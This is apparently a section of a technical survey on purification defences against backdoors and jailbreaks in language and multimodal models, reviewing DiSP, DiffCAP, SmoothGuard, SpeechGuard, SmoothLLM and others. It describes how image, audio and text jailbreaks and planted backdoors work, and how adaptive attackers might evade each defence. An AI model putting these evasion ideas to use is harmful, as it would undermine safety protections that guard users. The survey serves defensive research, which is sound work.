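Purification can also serve as a way of repairing the model, if the defender applies it to the training set. *DataElixir*, by Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), works as follows:

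1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Add noise to each training image and remove it with a diffusion model, five times over, and keep the last ten images of each round.
3. Have the trained model label these 50 images. A clean picture of a bird mostly stays a "bird". A poisoned one starts as "airplane", the attacker's label, and turns into "bird" as the trigger disappears.
4. Find the label for which such changes are abnormally common or varied.
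5. Replace the poisoned images with purified versions, correct their labels and train again.

This method keeps the data, unlike filters that delete suspicious samples. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, it found an average of 97.9% of them across eight attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.3%. Attack success on the final model averaged 1.5%, compared with 86.3% with activation clustering and 78.8% with spectral signatures. The final model's clean accuracy was 93.4%.

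The weak point is the diffusion model. When Zhou, Lv and colleagues trained it on data containing the same trigger, it learned to restore the trigger with the rest of the image, and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. The method still found 85% of the poisoned images, but the 700 or so it missed were enough for the attack to work. They also tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker runs triggered inputs through the same purifier, hoping that residue of the trigger had left a second backdoor in the final model. This attack succeeded less than 5% of the time.

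*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that needs no separate purifier. It protects models that answer questions about images. Most language models write from left to right, but these start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several passes. They can also handle masks in the image part of the input, and Wan and colleagues found that masking the right parts stops a trigger from working.

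Their method, DiSP, starts with the backdoored model and its training set. For each example, it estimates how much the beginning of the answer would change if a mask replaced a given piece of the image:

$$s_i=\tfrac12\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F\,J_i\,\Delta e_i .$$

$\Delta e_i$ is the difference between the vector for image piece $i$ and the mask's vector. $J_i$ describes how the model's outputs respond to a change in that piece, and $F$ weights the response by its effect on the answer's probabilities. DiSP masks the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of pieces, depending on the model, and has the model answer again. It then fine-tunes the model on the original images with the new answers.

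Wan and colleagues planted three backdoors in a model called LLaDA-V, using a black square as the trigger. The table gives attack success rates.

| Planted behaviour | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning without the poison | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 98.5% | 82.0% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| Inserts a fixed text | 92.5% | 15.0% | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| Calls a dog a boat | 94.5% | 39.0% | 78.5% | 0.5% |

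Scores on MMMU, a general test of questions about images, stayed within about one point of the backdoored model's. With random masks instead of the chosen ones, the attacks still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

The fourth column is surprising because the backdoor survives even with a perfect filter that removes every poisoned example. The retraining must have started from the backdoored model, since a model that never saw the trigger could not have learned it. Someone with a good filter and the original model could retrain from that model instead, so the comparison overstates DiSP's advantage. The result does show that more training on clean data may leave a backdoor almost untouched, as in *Sleeper Agents*. DiSP works better because its training set pairs the real trigger with harmless answers. Neural Cleanse attempts the same kind of training, but has to reconstruct the trigger first.

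DiSP also worked when up to half the data was poisoned, and when the trigger was a patch of noise, patches in all four corners or a faint image blended over the whole picture. None of these attacks was designed to defeat DiSP. An attacker who knew about it could use an object that people ask about as the trigger. Masking that object would stop the backdoor but also hide what the model had to describe, so its new answers would make poor training data.

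## Can purification stop jailbreaks carried by images and sound?

When a chat model accepts more than text, a jailbreak attacker can also hide a perturbation in images or audio. The attacker can type a harmful question and attach an image computed to make the model answer it, or ask the question aloud over faint noise computed for the same purpose.

Purification suits this kind of jailbreak because the perturbation depends on precise pixel values or sound samples, so a little random noise can disrupt it. The perturbation also carries no meaning that an honest user needs. The adversarial perturbations that DiffPure removes share both properties. However, the harmful request remains after purification, and the model still has to refuse it.

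### An early test with DiffPure

In 2023, the designers of an image jailbreak also tested a defence against it. Their attack does not aim at any particular question. It starts from 66 hateful sentences $y_1,\dots,y_{66}$ and searches for an image $v$ that makes the model likely to write them:

$$\min_{v}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{66}\log p\,(y_i \mid v).$$

After 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent, the attacker can pair the image with any harmful request. The image made MiniGPT-4 more willing to give advice on committing crimes, even though the sentences used to optimise the image contained no such advice. With changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, the success rate for requests about violence and crime rose from 50% to 80%. A comparable search for a text prompt took about 12 times as much computation and worked less well, because an attacker can't adjust words gradually the way they can adjust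 pixels.

The designers then cleaned the images with DiffPure, using Stable Diffusion as the diffusion model. They gave 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text to MiniGPT-4, and measured the share of continuations in which a classifier found at least one of six kinds of toxicity. With a harmless image, the share was 34.8%. The table gives the shares for adversarial images at three noise levels, each being the standard deviation of the noise DiffPure adds.

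| Largest change per pixel value | No purification | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

At the middle noise level, every result is within three points of the harmless image's 34.8%. At the other two levels, the faintest perturbation survived best, for no obvious reason, so a defender could hardly have chosen the right level without testing attacks. The last row is encouraging because a jailbreaker who uploads an image doesn't need to keep the perturbation small.

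None of these images came from an attacker who knew about DiffPure, and the designers warned that a more careful adaptive attack might defeat it. They also noted that a purifier protects only a model the defender operates. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the purifier.

### DiffCAP

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, proposed DiffCAP, which chooses the amount for each image separately:

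1. Compute the image's embedding with CLIP's image encoder.
2. Add a small amount of noise to the image.
3. Compute the new embedding and its cosine similarity to the previous one.
4. If the similarity is below 0.96, go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, stop adding noise and have a pretrained diffusion model remove it.
6. Give the cleaned image to the vision-language model.

If the similarities after three successive additions of noise are 0.80, 0.91 and 0.97, DiffCAP stops after the third. The idea is that the embedding changes a lot while the noise is still breaking up the perturbation, and settles once little of the perturbation is left.

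To find the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and adversarial images. At first, the similarities for the adversarial images differed from those for the clean ones. When the two groups were no longer statistically distinguishable, they used the average similarity of the clean images as the threshold. The defender therefore needs examples of attacks, and a different kind of perturbation might need a different threshold.

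Fu and colleagues give two theorems about DiffCAP. The first uses the condition from randomised smoothing to show that enough noise makes the correct answer the most likely one again, but it unrealistically assumes that the model favours the correct answer at every noise level, including almost pure noise. The second gives an upper bound on how much the embedding changes per step and shows that this bound falls as noise accumulates. With their noise schedule, however, the bound falls by only about 7% between noise levels of 0.01 and 0.075, the range in which DiffCAP usually stops, so the theorem explains little about where it stops. The embeddings of clean images also stabilise, so a stable embedding does not prove that the perturbation has gone.

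Most of the evidence for DiffCAP comes from tests on describing pictures and answering questions about them. The table gives results for the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The caption score measures agreement with human captions. The questions are about text in photographs, such as signs. FARE is the adversarially fine-tuned image encoder described earlier, and JPEG-DL is a trainable form of JPEG compression.

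| Defence | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Correct answers, clean | Correct answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffCAP almost cancels the attack and does less damage than DiffPure. It is also faster, at about 1.1 seconds per image in one captioning test, compared with DiffPure's 2.3. But it still blurs fine detail, and LLaVA's accuracy on text in clean photographs drops by almost nine points. The comparison with FARE probably favours the purifiers, because the attacks in this table accounted for FARE's weights but not for the purifiers.

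For the jailbreak test, Fu and colleagues used the attack from 2023 at 16/255 against a version of MiniGPT-4 with 13 billion parameters. They asked 40 harmful questions in four categories. The model gave 16 unsafe answers with a clean image, 24 with the adversarial image and 14 after DiffCAP cleaned that image. The category counts for the adversarial image add up to 27 rather than 24, so one of the published numbers must be wrong, but either total is well above the 16 for the clean image.

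With only 40 questions, the difference between 14 and 16 unsafe answers could easily be chance. Purification restored the model's ordinary refusal behaviour but did not improve it. That behaviour was poor, since MiniGPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 40% of the harmful questions even with a clean image. Reducing that rate requires better training or another defence, because even a perfect purifier can only restore the clean image.

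Fu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on captioning and question answering, but not on the jailbreak. The attacker could make changes of up to 8/255 and computed gradients as though DiffCAP had left the image unchanged, averaging over three random runs. With DiffCAP, LLaVA's caption score was 122.2 on clean images and 114.9 under this attack. The result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because Lee and Kim found that a similar shortcut for computing gradients made variants of DiffPure seem far more robust than they were.

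An adaptive attacker could also target DiffCAP's stopping rule, using a perturbation that keeps the image's embedding almost unchanged when a little noise is added. DiffCAP would then stop early and leave most of the perturbation intact. Fu and colleagues set a minimum noise level of 0.04 for attacks larger than 4/255, which limits this attack. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, that level adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14 to each pixel value, while a change of 16/255 is about 0.13. However, in deployment a defender does not know the size of the attack in advance, and so would have to apply the minimum to every image.

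### SmoothGuard and a vote among answers

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the image but does not remove it afterwards. It makes nine noisy copies, keeps the original as a tenth version, and has the vision-language model answer the user's question for each. It leaves the question's text unchanged because altering the text caused a severe drop in performance.

Ten freely written answers are rarely identical, so SmoothGuard replaces the vote count used in randomised smoothing with clustering. It converts each answer into a vector with a small language model, sorts the vectors into two clusters, and returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger cluster. Su and colleagues expect the larger cluster to contain the normal answers and the smaller one to contain those that the attack still influences.

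SmoothGuard was tested on harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of text and image pairs, but with its images replaced by a single adversarial image for each model. A safety classifier judged the answers. On LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate over seven categories fell from 41.4% to 23.5%. It fell from 51.3% to 16.9% for requests about fraud, but only from 54.1% to 45.9% for sexual content. On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, the attack rarely worked even without a defence, and its success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.8%.

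Su and colleagues do not report how often the same requests succeed with a harmless image. The remaining 23.5% may be LLaVA's ordinary rate of unsafe answers, or part of the attack may have survived. They also do not test the noise without the vote, so how much each contributes is unknown.

Voting can make matters worse for some requests because it reinforces whatever the model usually does once noise has weakened the attack. It helps only if the model usually refuses. Suppose the model answers unsafely on 30% of the noisy copies of one image, independently, and the clusters separate safe answers from unsafe ones. With ten answers, the unsafe ones form the majority about 5% of the time and tie about 10% of the time. If the model instead answers unsafely on 70% of the copies, they form the majority about 85% of the time.

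Adding noise reduced attack success on part of the benchmark from 58.8% without a defence to 30.9% at a noise level of 0.1 and about 26% at 0.3. In a separate test of ordinary usefulness, accuracy was highest between 0.1 and 0.2 and declined above 0.3. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation, and the language model that writes them is usually the part of the system that uses the most. Su and colleagues designed SmoothGuard for sound as well, but they tested it only on images and not against attackers who knew about it.

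### Drowning the perturbation in speech

In *SpeechGuard* (unrelated to the backdoor defence of the same name), Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) attacked and defended language models that answer spoken questions. They had people read 180 harmful questions aloud, which gave 360 recordings at two sampling rates. For each recording, they used projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that made the model likely to begin its answer with a compliant phrase, such as "Sure, here is how to rob a bank".

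They attacked only recordings that a model had answered safely, and counted a jailbreak when the new answer was both unsafe and relevant to the question. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of these recordings. Yet the perturbation averaged 62 to 68 decibels below the speech, depending on the model, or less than a thousandth of its amplitude.

The defence adds white noise to the waveform before the model processes it. The noise masks the perturbation, but the model's speech encoder handles ordinary noise well. The columns below show how much quieter the added noise is than the speech, with the noise getting louder from left to right.

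| Language model behind the speech encoder | No defence | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5, first trained on transcription | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Mistral, first trained on transcription | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| The same with extra safety training on text | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

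The faintest noise, on average only 2 to 8 decibels louder than the perturbation, stopped most of the attacks. Louder noise did not always stop more. The defence itself may cause some of the remaining jailbreaks, because random noise sometimes makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Peri and colleagues tested this using three versions of each recording with random noise and no attack. On the model with extra safety training, at least one version produced a jailbreak for 7.3% of the recordings at 30 decibels.

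Random noise was a bigger problem for SpeechGPT, a public model, than for the models Peri and colleagues had trained themselves. Noise at 30 or 60 decibels jailbroke SpeechGPT on 20% to 22% of recordings within three tries, while perturbations computed on other models worked on only 6% to 10%. A defender should therefore measure how a model responds to noise alone before using noise as protection.

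Noise also made the models less helpful. Peri and colleagues asked three of them 100 harmless questions each. At 30 decibels, helpful answers fell from 42 to 30 for Flan-T5, from 79 to 71 for Mistral and from 81 to 69 for the Mistral model with extra safety training. The researchers call this effect insignificant, but losing 8 to 12 helpful answers in every hundred would be noticeable in a product. They suggest training the models on noisy recordings, which might reduce the loss.

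They then tested an attacker who knew about the defence, using one of the Flan-T5 models with protective noise 24 decibels below the speech. The attacker took larger search steps, and the success rate rose from 2.5% to 68.2%, compared with 90.9% without the defence. The successful perturbations were on average only 10 decibels below the speech, with about a third of its amplitude and five times the amplitude of the protective noise. The search was limited to 100 steps, and Peri and colleagues expect that a longer one could succeed more often.

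This is the only one of the four purification tests in which an attacker adapted a jailbreak to the defence. How much the defence helps depends on who can hear the attack. If the attacker plays the sound near someone else's voice assistant, a perturbation at 10 decibels could give the attack away, so the defence makes the attack harder. If the attacker is the user, as in most jailbreaks, nobody else has to hear the recording, so its loudness doesn't matter. The defence then stops only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

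Wen and colleagues wrote in their survey, which covers speech, that defences specifically against audio-visual jailbreaks were lacking. This was already wrong, because the work by Peri and colleagues had appeared about a year earlier. Wen and colleagues' suggestion that removing perturbations may hinder a jailbreak is better supported, since it worked for both images and speech when the attacker did not adapt. None of the four tests involved video, so their claim that defences are lacking may still be true there.

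An attacker can also design a perturbation to be less fragile. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, included the echoes of many rooms in their search for jailbreak sounds, so that the sounds would still work when played through a loudspeaker. They report that three categories of defence had limited effect on this attack, especially when the attacker could only add sound after the user had finished speaking. A purifier that relies on perturbations being fragile is likely to do worse against those built to survive distortion.

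### Adding a protective signal or repairing activations

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, a survey by Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), describes two related defences for speech models that do not rely on the cleaned input alone.

Jin and colleagues (2025) add a computed signal to selected frequency bands of the mel spectrogram. The signal is meant to activate the model's own safety features while leaving the words intelligible. Because it pushes the model towards refusal, it could in principle reduce unsafe answers below the model's ordinary rate, which removing an attacker's perturbation cannot do. It could also make the model refuse harmless requests, so the benign refusal rate matters more here than for plain noise.

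SPIRIT, by Djanibekov and colleagues (2025), identifies the neurons that respond most strongly to adversarial recordings, then replaces their activations or sets them to zero while the model is running. This blocks the perturbation's effect without having to separate the perturbation from the speech. SPIRIT does not fit neatly into any of the three families, because it neither cleans the input nor retrains the model.

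SPIRIT needs access to the model's internal activity. Su and colleagues cite a 99% defence success rate for it. We cannot tell from that rate alone how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests, or whether an attacker who knows the chosen neurons could route the attack through others.

### Harmful requests with nothing to remove

Someone can write a request for bomb-making instructions on paper, photograph the note and ask a vision-language model to follow it. The image contains no computed perturbation, and the harmful part is legible text. A good purifier keeps text legible because honest users photograph menus, forms and road signs. The DiffCAP paper counts the method's losses on text in photographs as damage, so a better version would preserve the note even better.

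A purifier strong enough to make the note unreadable would do the same to the menu. To remove only the note, the defence would have to read both and judge what requests they contain, which is detection rather than purification. SmoothGuard's results do not cover this case because Su and colleagues replaced the benchmark's images with their adversarial one.

Added noise also leaves a harmful spoken request intact, whether plain or disguised, as long as the model can still understand the words. Feng and colleagues put 100 plainly worded harmful questions to ten speech models and got unsafe answers 7.1% of the time. When they rewrote the questions as role-play or fiction before turning them into speech, the rate rose to 37.6%.

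Other jailbreaks change how a request sounds without adding anything to it. In another test, Feng and colleagues varied the language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed of the voice, and counted an attack as successful if any version worked. The success rate was 45.8%, the highest of the attacks they compared. Adding white noise does not remove an accent or an angry tone. Repeating every request in one standard synthetic voice would remove both, but would not undo a translation into another language.

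Purifiers that use random noise are also vulnerable to repeated attempts, as DiffPure was. Even if each attempt has only a 2% chance of producing an unsafe answer, 50 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one.

A service could clean speech more thoroughly by giving the language model only a transcript. This discards the accent, the tone and any perturbation that does not change the transcript, but it keeps any jailbreak contained in the words. Chen and colleagues read out advanced text jailbreaks with a synthetic voice and found that most still worked on systems that transcribe speech first. On models that process the sound directly, the same kind of attack succeeded only 9.1% of the time on average, compared with 42.7% for text models. Transcription can therefore remove a jailbreak hidden in the waveform but leave the model more exposed to one in the wording.

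## Can purification stop jailbreaks written in text?

Faint noise can disrupt a perturbation in an image or a recording, but text has no equivalent. A pixel value can rise by one step in 255, whereas the smallest change to a sentence replaces a whole character, which can turn "now" into "not". A jailbreak that uses role-play or persuasion also contains nothing foreign to remove, as with the photographed note.

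The discreteness of text makes things harder for attackers too. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) could not find suffixes that were both effective and fluent. Automated search therefore tended to produce nonsense strings, which break easily. Most text purifiers were first tested on these strings.

### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

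Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the chat model received it. They tested this against GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the best-known version of the suffix search described earlier. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
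| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing cancels nearly all of the suffix's effect. Alpaca rarely refuses harmful requests even without the suffix, so removing it doesn't help. The attack success rate on Alpaca fell to 88% only because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

Performance on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to ordinary instructions, dropped by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then treated the answer as the user's message and thanked the user for the information.

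Retokenisation keeps the wording but changes how the tokeniser splits it into tokens. A tokeniser normally builds tokens by merging characters step by step. If it skips some merges at random, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". The model can still read the word, but a jailbreak suffix tuned to exact tokens may stop working.

Retokenisation that skipped 40% of merges worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco, but made no difference on Falcon. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Retokenisation also made the models more likely to answer plain harmful requests, probably because their safety training had used ordinary tokens. Jain and colleagues suggest also training models to refuse harmful requests with broken tokens.

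### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing to prompts:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, change a share $q$ of the characters at random. The defender can insert characters, swap them for others or overwrite a continuous stretch.
3. Have the model answer every copy.
4. Have a judge decide which answers are jailbroken, and take a majority vote.
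5. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority.

The random changes purify the input, and the vote is a separate step. Suppose there are nine copies, each jailbroken independently with probability $p$. The probability that at least five are jailbroken is

$$\sum_{t=5}^{9}\binom{9}{t}\,p^t(1-p)^{9-t}.$$

| Chance that one copy is jailbroken | Chance that the majority is jailbroken |
|---|---|
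| 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 98% |

As with SmoothGuard, the vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common, so it helps against a suffix that fails on most altered copies. If a role-play prompt still works on most copies, the defender would do better to answer one altered copy chosen at random.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM, using character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt, cut both rates to below 1%. PAIR was harder to stop. In this attack, one language model writes readable, persuasive prompts and revises them after each failure. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

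Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM is not differentiable, so they optimised suffixes against a differentiable substitute that smooths over tokens. These suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the search never used SmoothLLM's own replies, which are all that an attack like PAIR needs.

Random changes also damage harmless prompts. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each, accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Changing more characters lowers quality further.

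Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids this loss on a test of following instructions, with similar robustness. The variant flags a jailbreak only if every copy is jailbroken, and otherwise answers the original prompt. Taken literally, this rule would let attacks through, because a brittle suffix fails on most copies and the model would then answer the original prompt with the suffix intact. The tested version may instead have refused if the model refused any copy. The copies would then be used only to decide whether to refuse, which would make the variant a detector.

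### How much does SmoothLLM's guarantee cover?

Robey and colleagues derived a guarantee from the assumption that a suffix always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. The defender can then calculate the probability that random changes will alter at least $k$ characters in the suffix.

If SmoothLLM swaps 24 characters in a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, ten of the swaps fall in the suffix on average, and at least six do about 98% of the time. If the suffix always fails after six changes, each copy would therefore have at least a 98% chance of being safe.

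Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters, and found that attack success declines gradually instead of dropping to zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with character swaps, they fitted the curve

$$\text{success rate}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013 .$$

After six changes, about 4.4% of attacks still work, and according to the curve the rate never falls below 1.3%. PAIR needs more changes than GCG to reach the same rate.

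They therefore replace "always fails" with "succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$". With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $k=6$, each copy in the example is safe with probability at least $0.95\times0.98\approx0.93$. They recommend ten copies to reach a 95% chance of a safe result, although by their formula three copies give about 98.5%.

The estimate of $\varepsilon$ is the weak point because it is an average over many suffixes, while the formula needs a limit that holds for the particular suffix being used. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every change and the rest survive none. The average is 5%, but the majority vote always fails against the suffixes that survive, however many copies the defender makes. An attacker can look for those suffixes and reuse them. The guarantee also assumes an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

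### Rewrites that keep the meaning

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou et al., 2024) keeps the vote but replaces the random typing errors with rewrites. Its method, SemanticSmooth, has the model rewrite the prompt by correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting.

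Which rewrite works depends on the attack. Correcting the spelling changes much of a nonsense suffix but hardly affects a well-written role-play prompt, while a summary may drop the fictional setting. A small network therefore chooses the rewrite $T$ for each prompt. Ji and colleagues train it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[-J(F(T(x')))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[C(F(T(x)))\big].$$

Here $F$ is the chat model, $x'$ is a jailbreak and $x$ is a harmless prompt. $J$ is 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses, and $C$ is 1 if the answer is correct and −1 otherwise. The network thus learns from known jailbreaks, so it may choose badly for a new kind.

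Ji and colleagues report that SemanticSmooth resists GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks, and that it balances safety and usefulness better than earlier defences. However, their own examples show how rewriting can go wrong. The summary of one role-play jailbreak kept both the fictional setting and the instruction to begin with a compliant phrase. In a harmless prompt, changing the tense turned "write a detailed review" into "wrote a detailed review", which is no longer an instruction.

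### Working backwards from the answer

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced back-translation, which reconstructs the prompt from the model's reply. The chat model first answers the suspicious prompt, but the user doesn't see the answer. A language model then guesses what request could have led to that answer, and the chat model receives the guess as a new prompt. In one example, PAIR had disguised a request for help with a theft as a long role-play, and the reconstructed prompt was a single sentence asking for that help.

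An answer is only useful to the attacker if it addresses the harmful request, so it often reveals the intent more clearly than the prompt does. If the first answer is vague or in code, the request guessed from it may be wrong. The method also relies on the model refusing the plain request, so it would do little for a model like Alpaca.

### What happens to the harmful intent?

A rewriter can do three things with a harmful request, and the defender doesn't control which. It can make the intent clearer, as in the back-translation example, so that a well-trained model refuses. It can preserve the disguise, as the summary of the role-play did. Or it can drop the harmful part, so that the model safely answers a different question. A rewriter that drops unusual details will also distort honest requests, such as a nurse's question about an overdose.

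Rewriting can improve an attack. SemanticSmooth turned one nonsense suffix into readable instructions about content and format by correcting its spelling, and left the harmful request the same. A further paraphrase would probably keep those instructions. Translation is also risky, since models may refuse less reliably in languages they know less well. Ji and colleagues used French, which their models handle well.

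Attackers can target the rewriter, because it is also a language model. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as a paraphraser and found an input that made it output all ten tokens of a chosen adversarial string. An attacker could therefore send text that becomes a jailbreak only after rewriting. Their search required access to the paraphraser's weights, and they expect the attack to be harder against a secret paraphraser. SemanticSmooth uses the chat model itself to rewrite prompts, so anyone with the chat model's weights also has the rewriter's.

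### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, by Kumar and colleagues, is a detector with a different kind of guarantee. In the version for suffixes, the defender sets a maximum suffix length of $d$ tokens and deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to $d$. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system refuses if the filter flags any of them.

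If the attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The defence therefore catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original request, whatever the suffix. Unlike SmoothLLM's guarantee, this guarantee needs no assumption about how brittle suffixes are.

The number of checks the filter must make depends on how the attacker adds the text. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, it makes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 40 tokens long, the filter has to check every version with up to three tokens deleted, or 10,701 versions. Robey and colleagues consider the method impractical for most jailbreaks for this reason.

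More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions of each prompt overlap. The guarantee doesn't cover a role-play that rewords the request, because deleting parts of the role-play doesn't recover the plain request.

### What do these defences cost?

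The table sorts the methods by how they protect the model. $N$ is the number of copies.

| Method | Family | Extra work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Purification | One rewrite |
| Retokenisation | Purification | No extra call, but more tokens to process |
| SmoothLLM | Purification and a vote | $N-1$ more answers, $N$ judgements |
| SemanticSmooth | Purification and a vote | $N$ rewrites, $N-1$ more answers, $N$ judgements |
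| Back-translation | Purification if the model answers the reconstructed prompt, detection if that prompt only decides whether to refuse | One reconstruction, one more answer |
| Erase-and-check | Detection | One filter check per version of the prompt |

With ten copies of the prompt, SemanticSmooth needs about 30 model calls instead of one, or fewer if the judge is a simple search for refusal phrases. SmoothLLM can work with fewer copies. With two copies and 10% of characters swapped, it reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

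Robey and colleagues argue that attacking takes far more queries than defending, because GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix and SmoothLLM rarely needs more than 20 to stop it. But the defender must also run extra queries for every harmless prompt, and PAIR makes at most 20 attempts per request in a typical setup. With ten copies, SmoothLLM would generate 200 answers to defend against those 20 attempts.

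### Attacks on the defended model

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that, as of late 2023, gradient-based attacks had trouble getting past paraphrasing, but it called for adaptive attacks to test such defences. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) ran five attacks on models with the defences in place, so that the attacks could keep revising their prompts. Two of the five, TAP and LLMStinger, use a language model to write the prompts.

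The table gives success rates on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, as judged by a safety classifier. The last column measures how poorly the model predicts good answers to harmless prompts, so lower is better.

| Defence | I-GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | LLMStinger | Perplexity on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 91% | 98% | 91% | 99% | 7.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 86% | 85% | 90% | 83% | 95% | 7.6 |
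| Retokenisation | 80% | 81% | 87% | 74% | 93% | 8.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 73% | 72% | 73% | 66% | 79% | 10.2 |
| Back-translation | 65% | 60% | 66% | 58% | 68% | 10.5 |

Paraphrasing stopped GCG attacks on Vicuna in 2023, but it lowered the success rates here by only 4 to 8 percentage points. SmoothLLM lowered them by 19 to 25 points and back-translation by 27 to 33, but both noticeably worsened answers to harmless prompts. The drops were smaller on GPT-4o mini, where PAIR's success rate fell from 69% to 66% with paraphrasing, 60% with SmoothLLM and 56% with back-translation.

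The attacker's ability to revise prompts probably explains much of the difference from 2023, but the models, requests and judges also differ. The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. PAIR's success rate against SmoothLLM on Llama 3 was 73% according to the safety classifier, 57% by a rule-based measure and 43% by comparison with reference texts, so a large share of attacks still got through by all three measures. The three models tested (the third was OLMo 2) date from 2024. Newer models may refuse plain requests more reliably, which would make any successful purifier more useful.

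Kaneko and colleagues' own defence is a small language model trained to turn a jailbreak back into the plain request. Reinforcement learning then rewards rewrites that lead the chat model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. The rewriter also keeps learning during use from each prompt that the chat model refuses, which makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by slightly revising a refused prompt. On Llama 3, the defence reduced attack success rates to between 30% and 36%, and perplexity on harmless prompts fell slightly, to 7.0. Without the updates during use, success rates were between 45% and 62%. In this test by its own designers, the rewriter trained to expose intent did much better than a general paraphraser, but about a third of attacks still succeeded.

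Attacks spread over several turns pose a further problem, because each message may be harmless on its own. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite work in which psychological manipulation across turns raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points. Kaneko and colleagues rewrite only the last message, so whatever the attacker established in earlier ones remains. Rewriting the whole conversation at every turn would take more computation and could alter details that an honest user relies on later.

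## What can detection and optimisation do against jailbreaks?

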